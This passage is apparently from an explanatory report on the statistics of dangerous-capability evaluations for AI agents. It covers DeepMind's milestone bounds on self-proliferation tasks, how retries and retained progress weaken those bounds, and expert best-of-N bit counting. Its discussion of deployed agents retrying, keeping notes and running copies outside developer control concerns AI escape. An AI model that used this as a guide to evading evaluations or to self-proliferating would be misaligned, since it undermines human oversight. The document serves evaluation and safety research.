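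### What forty end-to-end failures would have shown

The plainest comparison is with forty failed attempts at the whole task. The standard tool here is the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives step by step. It is the success rate at which forty failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance:

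(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 8.8%

A uniform prior gives almost the same answer, 8.6%. DeepMind's bound for the Implement paper task, 1 in 2,735, is about 240 times tighter than the classical figure, although the forty milestone runs together cover only about as much work as ten full attempts. The agent would have to fail about 10,000 end-to-end runs in a row to give the same bound without milestones.

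The bound's extra strength comes from the product assumption. Only the ten runs at the first milestone began where a real attempt would begin. If that milestone is necessary, each of those ten failures is also a failure of the whole task, and together they put the success rate below 28.5%. The other thirty runs began from states that the agent had never reached in a milestone run. They are evidence about the whole task only if the agent would have to pass through those states and would do no better after reaching them by itself.

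The bound can be far too low even if the agent only rarely leaves the planned route. Suppose it does so in one attempt out of a hundred, and half of those attempts succeed. Its true success rate is then at least 0.5%, about 14 times the bound. Milestone runs could easily miss this, because an agent that takes another route never produces the intermediate result the evaluator is looking for, so the run counts as a failure. Experiments on other tasks have found underestimates of this kind. The bound would also be weaker if failures at different milestones shared a cause.

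## How milestone estimates compare with measured success rates

An evaluator can test the product formula on tasks that an agent sometimes completes, by multiplying the milestone success rates and comparing the result with the success rate of full attempts. Højmark and colleagues did this in 2024 with ten tasks of their own. Their estimates were close to the measured rates when an attempt had to follow the planned route to count as a success, but too low when it only had to reach the right final answer.

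### Ten tasks, graded two ways

The tasks involved running Python code, using a terminal and solving logic and maths problems. In "scavenger hunt", the agent works through a series of folders, each with a puzzle that leads to the next file. In "agent script", it modifies a simple program, runs it, and modifies it again based on the output. Eight tasks had two or three milestones, one had five and one had eight. The researchers picked tasks in which each stage uses the result of the one before, which should favour the milestone method. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the other four.

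For each task, DeepMind's researchers ran 100 full attempts of at most 30 messages, then 100 runs at each milestone. A run at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, with its full transcript and remaining message allowance. The prompt was the same throughout and told the agent which intermediate answers to submit and when.

They then graded the full attempts twice. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right value for every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. Outcome grading required only the right final answer. The upper estimate in the table is the 97.5th percentile, calculated with DeepMind's Bayesian procedure.

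| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper estimate | Measured, strict | Measured, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
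| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

With strict grading, nine of the ten measured rates fell inside the 97.5% interval, and agent script was the exception. Eight of the ten central estimates were a little low, but a split that uneven could be chance. Multiplying the milestone success rates seems to be a sound way to estimate the success rate on a whole task.

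With outcome grading, seven of the ten measured success rates were above the upper estimate, and all ten were above the central estimate. Two of the seven, marathon pace and Collatz sequence, exceeded the upper estimate by less than two percentage points, which is well within the noise of 100 runs. Scavenger hunt and freon volume exceeded it by 31 and 26 points, far too much to be noise.

### Successes that left the planned route

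Both gradings apply to the same 100 attempts at each task, so the difference between the last two columns is the number of attempts that reached the right answer without passing every milestone. This happened in 33 of the 79 successes on scavenger hunt. Across all ten tasks, it happened in 121 of 582 successes, or about one in five, even though the prompt had told the agent what the milestones were.

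The researchers found several reasons why milestones exclude valid solutions:

- **A different order.** An agent can fill in a crossword in almost any sequence, and a fixed order of milestones counts only one of them.
- **A skipped stage.** One task had a stage with twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed everything before it could still get through one time in twelve by guessing.
- **An unforeseen method.** The solution to one maths problem was supposed to go through kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour instead.
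- **Progress the grader missed.** Besides the forgotten and badly formatted submissions that come with automatic grading, models could sometimes guess the output of a long program without running it.

In all four cases the agent can still do the task, which is what a safety evaluator wants to know.

The harder the planned route is, the more successes by other routes can raise the total relative to the estimate. Other routes can at most double the success rate of an agent that completes the planned route half the time, but they may account for nearly all the successes of one that almost never completes it. On agent script, the hardest task, the measured rate was ten times the upper estimate.

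### Why a similar product works in engineering

Subset simulation, the engineering method that Højmark and colleagues compare with milestones, also multiplies conditional probabilities, but no side route can skip its intermediate events because they are all thresholds on one scale. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes the method as turning a rare failure into a sequence of more frequent, *nested* events that gradually approach it. If a dam fails when the water reaches ten metres, for example, any flood that causes failure has already passed six and eight. The chance of failure is therefore exactly the chance of reaching six, times the chance of reaching eight given six, times the chance of reaching ten given eight.

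Milestones are nested only if the task happens to force them to be, which Build product, for instance, does not.

The two methods also get their intermediate cases differently. Subset simulation generates new ones at each level by randomly changing cases that have already reached that level and keeping those that stay above the threshold. The milestone method restarts from a fixed golden solution or from the agent's own earlier successes, even if there are only a few.

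Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators borrow more from the study of rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) has since done so for a narrower problem. It estimates how often a model's top choice for the next token will be one particular token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It uses the model's internal activations, where the gap between the target token's score and the highest competing score gives a continuous measure of how close the event is. There is no obvious equivalent for measuring how close an agent is to succeeding when it is halfway through a task such as setting up a server.

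### Starting states can bias the estimate either way

The one failure under strict grading, on the Agent script task, probably has a different cause. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions looked poor. The 100 runs at the second milestone started from those seven solutions, each used about fourteen times. Almost none succeeded, and the estimate for the whole task was 0.1%.

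When the researchers repeated the second stage from a golden solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Since the first-stage rate was about 7%, this implies that the agent passed the second stage more than half the time, compared with roughly 1% when it continued from its own work. The model and instructions were the same in both cases, so its success rate at that stage depended heavily on the files it started with.

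The measured strict rate of 1% lies between the two estimates, but it comes from a single success in 100 attempts. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success about a quarter of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 4.3% would produce one or none about 7% of the time. The large difference between the two starting states is well supported, but there is only weak evidence that one was too harsh and the other too generous, or about which came closer to the truth.

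Even a well-made starting state can mislead if the stages share a cause. Suppose an agent adopts a good plan in half its attempts and a bad one in the rest, and that it passes each of two stages 90% of the time with the good plan and 10% with the bad one. Its true success rate is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%. It passes the first stage half the time, and the estimate then depends on how the evaluator starts the second:

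| Start of the second stage | Second-stage rate | Estimate for the task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own successful runs, nine in ten of which have the good plan | 82% | 41% |
| Prepared files, with the agent choosing a plan afresh | 50% | 25% |
| A golden solution that includes the good plan | 90% | 45% |

A milestone estimate is correct only if each stage starts from the agent's own earlier runs, because these preserve the dependence between stages. Højmark and colleagues started stages this way, but DeepMind started them from golden solutions, so the good results under strict grading don't fully carry over to DeepMind's procedure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that dependence between steps can push the joint success rate well above or below the product of the individual step rates.

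### How far this evidence reaches

The experiment covers ten short tasks and two old models. Nine of the ten measured rates were 20% or higher, even with strict grading, so the experiment has almost no data in the lower range that DeepMind cared about. It also tested estimates built mostly from observed successes, whereas DeepMind's tightest bounds came from records with no successes.

Most of these limits make the result more worrying for the method, though, because they should have made its estimates more accurate. The tasks were more sequential than most real work, the agents knew the milestones, and the starting states came from the agents' own runs. Self-proliferation tasks such as building a product leave much more room for improvisation.

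### Tests on newer agents

In more recent work on coding and software agents, such estimates have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The closest parallel to the 2024 result comes from Postman, which makes tools for working with APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services. For each model and service, they predicted the chain's success rate by multiplying the success rates on the single subtasks.

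For two subtasks the prediction was accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. For twenty, it was 41.4%, while the agents actually succeeded 74.4% of the time. (Both figures leave out two services in which no model passed many of the longer chains.)

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later steps depended on. The median successful run on a chain of twenty subtasks made just 14 tool calls, so agents must have skipped or combined many subtasks. Second, a model that can handle the early part of a service tends to handle the later part too. Wan and colleagues do not work out how much each explanation contributes. The skipping is partly due to how this benchmark grades, but it also happens when an evaluator defines milestones that a task doesn't really require.

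*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software repairs, suggests the opposite. It gave seven models chains of related bugs, about three per chain, in real Python projects. The share of bugs fixed was 58.9% when every bug started from a codebase with the correct earlier fixes already in place, much like a golden solution, and 36.5% when the agent worked on top of its own earlier changes.

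That drop exaggerates the problem for the milestone method because it includes bugs that the agent attempted after getting an earlier one wrong, while the product formula only covers attempts in which every earlier step succeeded. The better comparison is the share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug, which was 20.0% from clean starting states and 17.0% in continuous work. Clean starts therefore made the agents look slightly better than they were. In a few cases continuous work went better, which Jin and colleagues attribute to useful context left by a correct fix, but the gains were one or two chains in a hundred and could easily be chance.

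*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Scores on separate milestones of software development were above 80%, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%. These results show that work inherited from earlier milestones matters a great deal. They don't test the formula, because the scores combine the new features an agent added with the existing ones it broke, and nobody multiplied the separate scores to predict the continuous one.

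Controlled experiments suggest why clean starts help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

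However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a related weakness in two such reasoning models. In four experiments with the analysis fixed in advance, the models were given the same task at two lengths. When the task had twice as many steps, they did worse on the first steps, even though these were identical in both versions. The largest part of the effect seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A stage can therefore be easier on its own than at the start of a longer task, in which case an evaluator who tests it alone will overestimate the agent.

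Curves that plot success against task length can't show which of these effects is larger. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the data well, as one would expect if long tasks consisted of many similar stages. Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. But Zhao proves that the same pattern can also arise when the risk is constant within each task and some tasks are harder than others. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the average risk falls.

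Starting states that are too clean make the safety bound too high, which is cautious, while overlooked routes to success make it too low, which understates the risk. An evaluator can't count on these errors to cancel out.

### Which tasks suit the method, and how to check

DeepMind's Bitcoin wallet task remains the best fit among those with known milestones. A more extreme case is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates a model's success rate per move by testing a random sample of moves. The prompt fixes the strategy, so the correct position before every move is known in advance. The error rate changed little as the number of disks grew. Few tasks outside puzzles have all these properties.

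For anything less tidy, the studies above suggest a specific check for each way the estimate can go wrong:

| Possible fault | Likely effect on the estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier stage isn't necessary | Too low | Run the reference solution for the last stage from the very beginning; it should fail |
| Other orders or methods work | Too low | Let full attempts continue after a missed milestone, and grade them by the final result as well |
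| The grader misses progress | Too low | Read the failed runs, and confirm that the grader accepts several different correct solutions |
| The starting state is unrepresentative | Either | Repeat a stage from two different golden solutions and, where possible, from the agent's own work |
| The stage is easier on its own | Too high | Compare the first milestone's success rate in separate runs with its rate in full attempts |
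| Each stage gets a fresh budget | Too high | Carry over the remaining steps, or cap the total |

Wan and colleagues built the first of these checks into their benchmark wherever a later subtask depended on an earlier one. The comparison for the first milestone requires very little extra work from DeepMind's team, since they always ran full attempts before turning to milestones.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose summarizing the overall comparison as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted success rate to the observed one. A negative value means the prediction was too low. The value is −0.70 for scavenger hunt with outcome grading, −0.59 for the twenty-step API chains and +0.16 for the repair chains. They advise evaluators to fix the stages and starting states before testing, repeat the calculation with several reasonable divisions of the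 task, and draw a firm conclusion only if the sign stays the same.

They also point out that an agent can solve one stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the prepared state for the next, for example by building a website with a different framework. The measured success rates may then belong to stages that could never occur together in one attempt.

Milestone estimates can be compared usefully with measured success rates only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Peng and colleagues note that the ratio becomes unstable when the predicted rate is close to zero, and that a record of only failures has little diagnostic value. Gemini had only failures on Implement paper. In such cases, an evaluator can run the checks on a stronger agent or an easier version of the task, but must then assume that the weaker agent's rare successes would come about in the same way.

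## What the bound implies for repeated or related attempts

DeepMind's bound on the chance of success at the Implement paper task, below 1 in 2,700, applies to one complete trial, in which the agent starts from scratch and either finishes the task or fails. But a deployed agent can try again the next day, or a hundred copies can try at once, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

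If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 2,700, that chance is just under 1% for 27 trials and reaches 50% after about 1,900. This calculation assumes that every trial starts from scratch, which is often wrong. For example, an agent that downloads wallet software in one attempt but fails to create a wallet still has the software in the next.

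### A budget of attempts

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a task as *k* milestones that an agent must pass in order, with a budget of *B* attempts. One attempt is one try at one milestone. After a success the agent moves on to the next milestone. After a failure, it goes back as far as a fixed rule requires:

- Under **full reset**, it returns to the very beginning.
- Under **full retention**, it stays where it is and has lost only the attempt.
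- With **checkpoints**, it returns to the last checkpoint it passed.

Suppose the agent passes every milestone with the same small probability *p*. Under full reset it needs *k* successes in a row. Such a run could begin at any of *B* − *k* + 1 places in the budget and has probability *p*ᵏ at each, so the chance of completing the task is about *Bp*ᵏ. Under full retention the *k* successes can fall anywhere among the *B* attempts, in about *B*ᵏ/*k*! ways, so the chance is about (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!. Both approximations require a large budget and a small *p*. The first also requires *Bp*ᵏ to be small, and the second requires the same of *Bp*.

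Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, and the agent gets 100 attempts. Its probability of completing the task is about 1 in 10 billion under full reset, 1 in 200 million with a single checkpoint after the second milestone, and 1 in 240,000 under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the probability under full reset, but multiplies it by roughly 16 under full retention.

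Full retention seems to be the better description of most self-proliferation tasks, since files stay on the disk and accounts stay open. But the agent can lose more than one attempt if a cloud provider closes its account or the target of a phishing email reports the email. A developer could also impose something close to full reset by wiping the machine after every failure, but nobody would do that for a copy running on a server the developer doesn't control, which is the situation these tests are about.

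### Ten attempts or 169

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this model to the Implement paper record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find every combination of milestone success rates that would give forty failures at least a 2.5% chance.
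2. For each combination, calculate the chance of completing the task within a given budget.
3. Find the largest budget for which this chance stays at or below 1% for all the combinations.

| After a failure | Unit | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the beginning | Attempts, by formula | 169 |
| Back to the beginning | Attempts, by computer-assisted proof | 185 |
| Back to the beginning | Complete trials | 166 |
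| Progress kept | Attempts | 10 |

The first figure follows from the classical limit of about 1 in 16,600 for four successes in a row, which corresponds to a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. In a budget of *B* attempts, a run of four can begin at *B* − 3 places. With 166 places, the chances add up to just under 1%, so the budget is 169 attempts.

This formula is slightly too cautious, because a successful run can begin only when the agent is back at the start, and a trial that fails at the third milestone has used up three attempts. The researchers therefore also used a computer to divide the range of possible success rates into about 1.3 million boxes and bound the risk in each one. This proved that a budget of 185 attempts keeps the risk within 1%. The method can't prove a higher budget, because at 186 attempts equal success rates of 8.8% give a risk slightly above 1%.

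A complete trial runs from the beginning until the agent fails or finishes, so in this task it takes one to four attempts. An agent with such low success rates nearly always fails at the first milestone, so the budget in trials is close to the budget in attempts. At a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, a trial takes 1.1 attempts on average, and 166 trials take about 182 attempts. If each copy of the agent makes one independent trial, the budget is 166 copies.

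An attempt is also a full run at one of DeepMind's milestones, with as many steps as the testers allowed, rather than a single command. The budgets therefore apply only if a deployed agent achieves no more per attempt than it did in testing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual caps on an agent's compute changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. One long attempt in deployment could contain the equivalent of several test attempts.

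The figure of ten is the main concern. If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, it can fail at most six of ten attempts and still complete all four milestones. DeepMind's own test consisted of forty attempts, all of which failed. The next table shows the highest chance of completion consistent with those failures at 97.5% confidence. The full-reset column is based on the formula.

| Attempts | Full reset | Full retention |
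|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 98% |

These results are therefore compatible with almost any chance of success for an agent that keeps its files and makes a hundred attempts. Gemini 1.0 may still have been unlikely to succeed, since its true success rates could have been far below 8.8%, but ten runs per milestone are too few to tell.

More testing raises the budget of attempts far less when progress is kept. With twenty failures per milestone, the formula gives a budget of 2,427 attempts under full reset, while the budget under full retention rises only from 10 to 19. With forty failures per milestone, the budget is 37,061 under full reset and 37 under full retention. For a task with three milestones and ten failures at each, the budgets are only 8 and 4, respectively.

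For large deployments, the gap is too large to close in practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that a developer would need about 1,200 failures under full reset, or 16 million under full retention, to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts.

The rule for failures also affects how the runs should be divided among milestones. Suppose an agent has to pass three milestones without a failure, then reaches a checkpoint with one milestone left. Given enough attempts, it will almost certainly pass the last one, so failures there are weak evidence about the overall risk. For large budgets and small risks, the best plan divides nearly all the runs equally among the first three. DeepMind's ten runs per milestone suit full reset or full retention, where an equal division is best or close to it.

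### What the 97.5% refers to

DeepMind's Bayesian bound is a credible bound, while the budgets above come from a confidence procedure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on statistics for small AI tests, notes that people often mistake confidence intervals for credible intervals.

The two can disagree even for a single milestone. After ten failures, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 28.5%. If the agent's true success rate is 29%, it will fail all ten runs 3.3% of the time, and each time the evaluator will report a bound that is too low. A confidence procedure has to keep the chance of this error at or below 2.5% for every possible success rate, so after ten failures it gives 30.8%.

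The credible bound is still valid. At a true rate of 5%, for example, it is never too low. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) notes that Bayesian intervals contain the true rate exactly as often as they should on average, if the true rates are distributed as the prior assumes. For one milestone the practical difference is small, and intervals from a uniform prior are known to do well by the confidence standard too.

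Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare their result with DeepMind's bound, and they note that DeepMind claimed no guarantee for a series of attempts. DeepMind's bound gives 27 trials and the confidence procedure gives 166. This difference therefore does not suggest a mistake in either calculation, because only DeepMind's depends on a prior.

### When attempts share a cause

The budgets assume that an agent's chance of passing its next milestone is never higher than the rate in testing, whatever has happened so far. An average chance at or below that rate isn't enough. The agent may remember, plan and take advice from a user, as long as this never raises its chance above that rate.

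Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a task with two milestones, a budget of two attempts and full retention. A hidden factor, fixed before the agent begins, is favourable with probability *r*. Every attempt succeeds if the factor is favourable and fails if it is not. An evaluator who tests each milestone in fresh runs will find a success rate of *r* at both and multiply the two rates to get *r*². But the agent completes the task whenever the factor is favourable, so its true chance of success is *r*.

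If *r* is 5%, the estimated chance is 1 in 400 and the true chance is 1 in 20. With four milestones, the estimate falls to 1 in 160,000, while the true chance is still 1 in 20. Real cases would be less extreme, but outcomes could still be linked, for example if a website blocks automated visitors on some days and not on others.

If such a factor could affect the results, forty failures show much less. Suppose the factor is drawn separately for each test run. Each failure then shows only that the factor was unfavourable in that run, so the forty failures provide no more evidence than forty failed attempts at the whole task, and they can't exclude an 8.8% chance of completing the task in a single trial. The bound of 1 in 16,600 is almost 1,500 times tighter, entirely because of the assumption that attempts don't share a cause.

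*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) works out the general version of this problem for software such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Engineers often can't test a whole system, and multiplying the failure rates of its programs is risky because different programs may well fail on the same input. The paper therefore looks for the worst case that fits the tests, in which all the probability of failure comes from one fault that affects a whole set of components together.

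For a system that fails only if every component fails, Bishop and Povyakalo bound the probability of failure at ln(1/α)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of failure-free tests and 1 − α is the confidence level. The milestone problem has the same structure, with success in place of failure, because the agent completes the task only if it succeeds at every milestone. With forty failures and 97.5% confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/40, or 9.2%, and the exact worst case is the 8.8% found above. The bound is the same however the forty runs are divided among the milestones, even if all of them are at the first.

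Even a bound near 9% requires the test runs to be independent. Bishop and Povyakalo can defend this assumption for a reactor protection system, because operators normally reset it after each shutdown and the software always starts in the same state. Agent test runs have more shared causes of failure. A broken browsing tool or a mistyped server name could make a whole batch of runs fail, and forty such failures would provide about as much evidence as one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that bounds based on independence can be quite optimistic when there is strong evidence that runs are positively correlated.

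It is hard to say how common this is among AI agents. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs contained only successes or only failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A shared fault could produce this pattern, but so could a mix of tasks that are easy for a model and tasks it can't do. Zhao found no sign that runs started close together in time agreed more often than runs started further apart, but the check would usually have missed a modest correlation.

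Dependence can also make retries *less* dangerous. In *Hippo* (2026), a study of agents that learn from experience, an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts at website tasks, and it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. If every task had the same 64.3% success rate and attempts were independent, the second figure would be above 99.9%. Presumably the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Similarly, if the hidden factor in the two-milestone example stays the same for all the agent's attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once is already *r* on the first attempt and doesn't rise with more attempts.

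### What no test run checks

Applying the results of the milestone runs to a deployed agent requires three more assumptions, and repeating the same test would not show whether any of them holds.

The first assumption is that prepared starting states can stand in for the ones an agent reaches by itself. Zhao's experiments suggest that prepared states may be easier to work from, in which case the bound would still hold. When a model received the second half of a 48-step calculation as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to that of an ordinary 24-step task. But these experiments used arithmetic, and an agent that has written half a program may understand its own code better than a golden solution written by someone else. In that case, the test would understate what the agent can do.

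The second assumption is that there is no other route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues found that agents do complete tasks in ways that milestones miss, and retries make this a bigger problem. If a route outside the milestones works in 0.5% of independent trials, the chance that it works at least once passes 1% at the third trial and reaches 56% after 166.

Finally, the agent must not get better between attempts. A milestone run normally starts with no memory of earlier failures, but a deployed agent may keep notes. *LEAF* (2026), a study of AI agents controlling robots, let agents retry 57 task instances they had failed. Within three retries, agents solved 14 with no record of their earlier attempts and 36 with the full history.

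Other results are less clear. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) gave agents a similar chance to retry a visual puzzle and found no effect of memory on completion. In their summaries of 24 failures, the agents always blamed execution or observation. They proposed continuing with the failed plan or testing it again in 15 of the summaries, and never proposed a different plan. *SEAR* (2026) found that agents did learn from experience, although part of the gain came from making more attempts. Their library of saved skills helped most when the model already succeeded sometimes, and helped little when it almost always failed.

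That last finding is mildly reassuring for a model with forty failures and no successes. However, a little learning would invalidate the bound. If an agent's success rate at each of the four milestones doubled from 8.8% to 17.6%, its chance of completing a trial would be 16 times as high, and the budget would fall from 166 trials to 10.

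## Counting an expert's help in bits

Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra have identical milestone records on the Implement paper task, so those runs don't show whether one model came closer to passing than the other. DeepMind used expert best-of-N to distinguish such cases, assuming that an agent close to succeeding needs less help than one far from it.

### What happens at each step

At each step, the expert works down a ranked list of N proposed actions (16 in DeepMind's tests) and can help only by choosing one of them. According to Højmark and colleagues, the scaffold first removes duplicates and sorts the rest by joint probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in the text. The evaluator then counts the expert's choice as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, where *i* is the rank of the chosen action.

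The expert takes the first useful action even if a better one appears further down. Sorting by joint probability also favours short texts, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A carefully reasoned proposal can therefore rank below a hasty one-line command.

| Rank of the chosen action | Probability the formula assigns | Charge in bits | Charge if each rank were half as likely as the one before |
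|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 12 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 30 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 110 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 16 | 1 in 272 | 8.1 | 16 |

UK Government BEIS prints the formula with rounding-up brackets around *i*(*i* + 1), where they have no effect because that product is always a whole number. If the brackets belong around the logarithm, rank 2 counts as 3 bits and rank 3 as 4 bits.

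### Where the formula comes from

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, in Claude Shannon's information theory, learning that an event with probability *p* has happened gives −log₂ *p* bits, so an event with a 1 in 8 chance gives 3 bits. To apply this rule to the expert's choice, the evaluator has to decide in advance how likely each rank is to be chosen.

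DeepMind's team assigned rank *i* the probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). These numbers form a proper distribution because each one equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1). When they are added up, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … + 1/(N(N + 1)) = 1 − 1/(N + 1)

The sum approaches 1 as N grows. Højmark and colleagues consider the choice reasonable. The probability falls with rank, so the expert supplies more information by picking a less likely action. The decline is slow enough to leave some weight on later ranks. If the probability halved at each rank, a pick at rank 16 would count as 16 bits instead of 8.1.

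Similar formulas are common in data compression, where a code has to represent whole numbers of unknown size. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a simple one that uses 2 log₂ *k* + 1 bits for the number *k*. Like DeepMind's formula, it assigns 1 bit to the number one, and for larger numbers the two results are within a bit of each other.

The model's probabilities affect the bit count only by determining the order of the proposals. A pick at rank 1 counts as one bit whether the model would choose that action 99% or 30% of the time.

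### An example with four choices

Suppose an agent has a Bitcoin wallet but has failed all ten runs at generating an address, and an expert now guides it through the milestone:

- The agent's top proposal is to list the wallet program's commands, which is sensible. The expert takes it, for 1 bit.
- The top proposal is now to read the help text for one of those commands. That costs another bit.
- The two most probable proposals for creating the address both leave out a required option. The expert takes the third, for 3.6 bits.
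- The top proposal would save the address to a folder that doesn't exist. The second uses the right folder and costs 2.6 bits.

The total is 8.2 bits. Each bit halves the probability, so Højmark and colleagues convert a total of *b* bits into a success rate of 2⁻ᵇ. That is the same as multiplying the probabilities in the table:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/288

By this estimate, the agent would pass the milestone unaided about once in 288 attempts. The two steps at which the agent needed no help account for a factor of four in that figure.

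### When none of the proposals works

An action that the agent takes 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of appearing among 16 samples, so the expert will sometimes find nothing worth choosing. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor UK Government BEIS explains how many bits DeepMind counted for such a step. The formula leaves 1/17 of the probability unassigned when N is 16, and the evaluator could treat that as the chance that no proposal is useful. But this would add only 4.1 bits, about half as many as a useful action at rank 16, which would be an odd way to score a complete failure. Sampling again without adding bits would also be generous, since the agent would get extra chances that aren't counted.

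The order of DeepMind's methods suggests that the team switched to the golden solution, which a human wrote, and multiplied the model's probabilities for each of its tokens. The product covers only the tokens the agent would have to write. The instructions and command outputs are context, so they affect the model's probabilities, but the agent doesn't have to predict them.

This gives a lower bound because the agent's full success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would succeed, and the golden solution is only one of them. The bound also requires the agent to sample from the same probabilities that the team used for scoring, and the computer to respond to each command as it did for the human. Counting more solutions would raise the bound very slowly. A million different solutions, each as improbable as the earlier example of 200 tokens with an 80% chance per token,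 would add up to only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A high bound could reveal an unexpectedly capable agent, but a tiny bound doesn't rule out a high success rate.

Golden solutions also produce much larger bit counts than an expert's choices. The 200-token solution adds 64 bits, while a choice among 16 proposals adds at most 8.1. Another hundred tokens of explanation with the same average probability would have raised the solution's count by 32 bits without any change in the agent's ability. Gemini's totals for the ten tasks run to more than 10,000 bits. Reaching that number through expert choices alone would take over 1,200 of them, even if every one were at rank 16, so golden solutions probably account for much of those totals.

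### Why easy steps look hard

The most serious objection to the conversion is that it underestimates an agent's chance of success on tasks with many easy steps. A step counts as one bit even when the agent's first choice is perfect, so a task of twenty trivial steps adds up to at least 20 bits, which converts to an estimated chance of success of at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An agent that almost never fails the task gets the same estimate as one that would need years of attempts.

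Højmark and colleagues use this to argue that no formula could turn the bit count into an accurate success rate. They imagine an easy task with few bits and a hard task with many, then add pointless steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after finding a bug. Each step adds one bit but barely changes the chance of success. After enough of them, the two tasks have about the same bit count, though the agent still nearly always completes the easy one and hardly ever the hard one. A formula based on the bit count would predict about the same success rate for both, so it would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

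The researchers think that counting bits differently might reduce the problem but not remove it. Counting zero bits for the first rank, for example, would correct the estimate for the twenty trivial steps. But it would also give an estimate of 100% to an agent that always ranks the right action first but has only a 30% chance of taking it at each step. If any other action were fatal, that agent would complete twenty steps about once in 29 billion attempts. DeepMind's formula gives one in a million, which is also far too high. No bit count based on rank alone can show how often the agent would take the right action.

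This less clearly refutes DeepMind's use of the method. UK Government BEIS describes the bits as a way to distinguish agents that are close to a capability from those far away, which doesn't require converting bits into probabilities. But a bit count also grows when an agent works in smaller steps. One agent might write a single script with five commands, and another might run the same five commands separately. If the expert accepts every top proposal, the scores are 1 bit and 5 bits, although the second agent may simply be more careful.

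### The correction that the method lacks

Højmark and colleagues explain the bias by comparing the method to importance sampling, a standard way of estimating rare events. The idea is to make the event common on purpose, record how often it happens, and then correct for the interference. Each result *x* gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is its probability under normal conditions and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered experiment.

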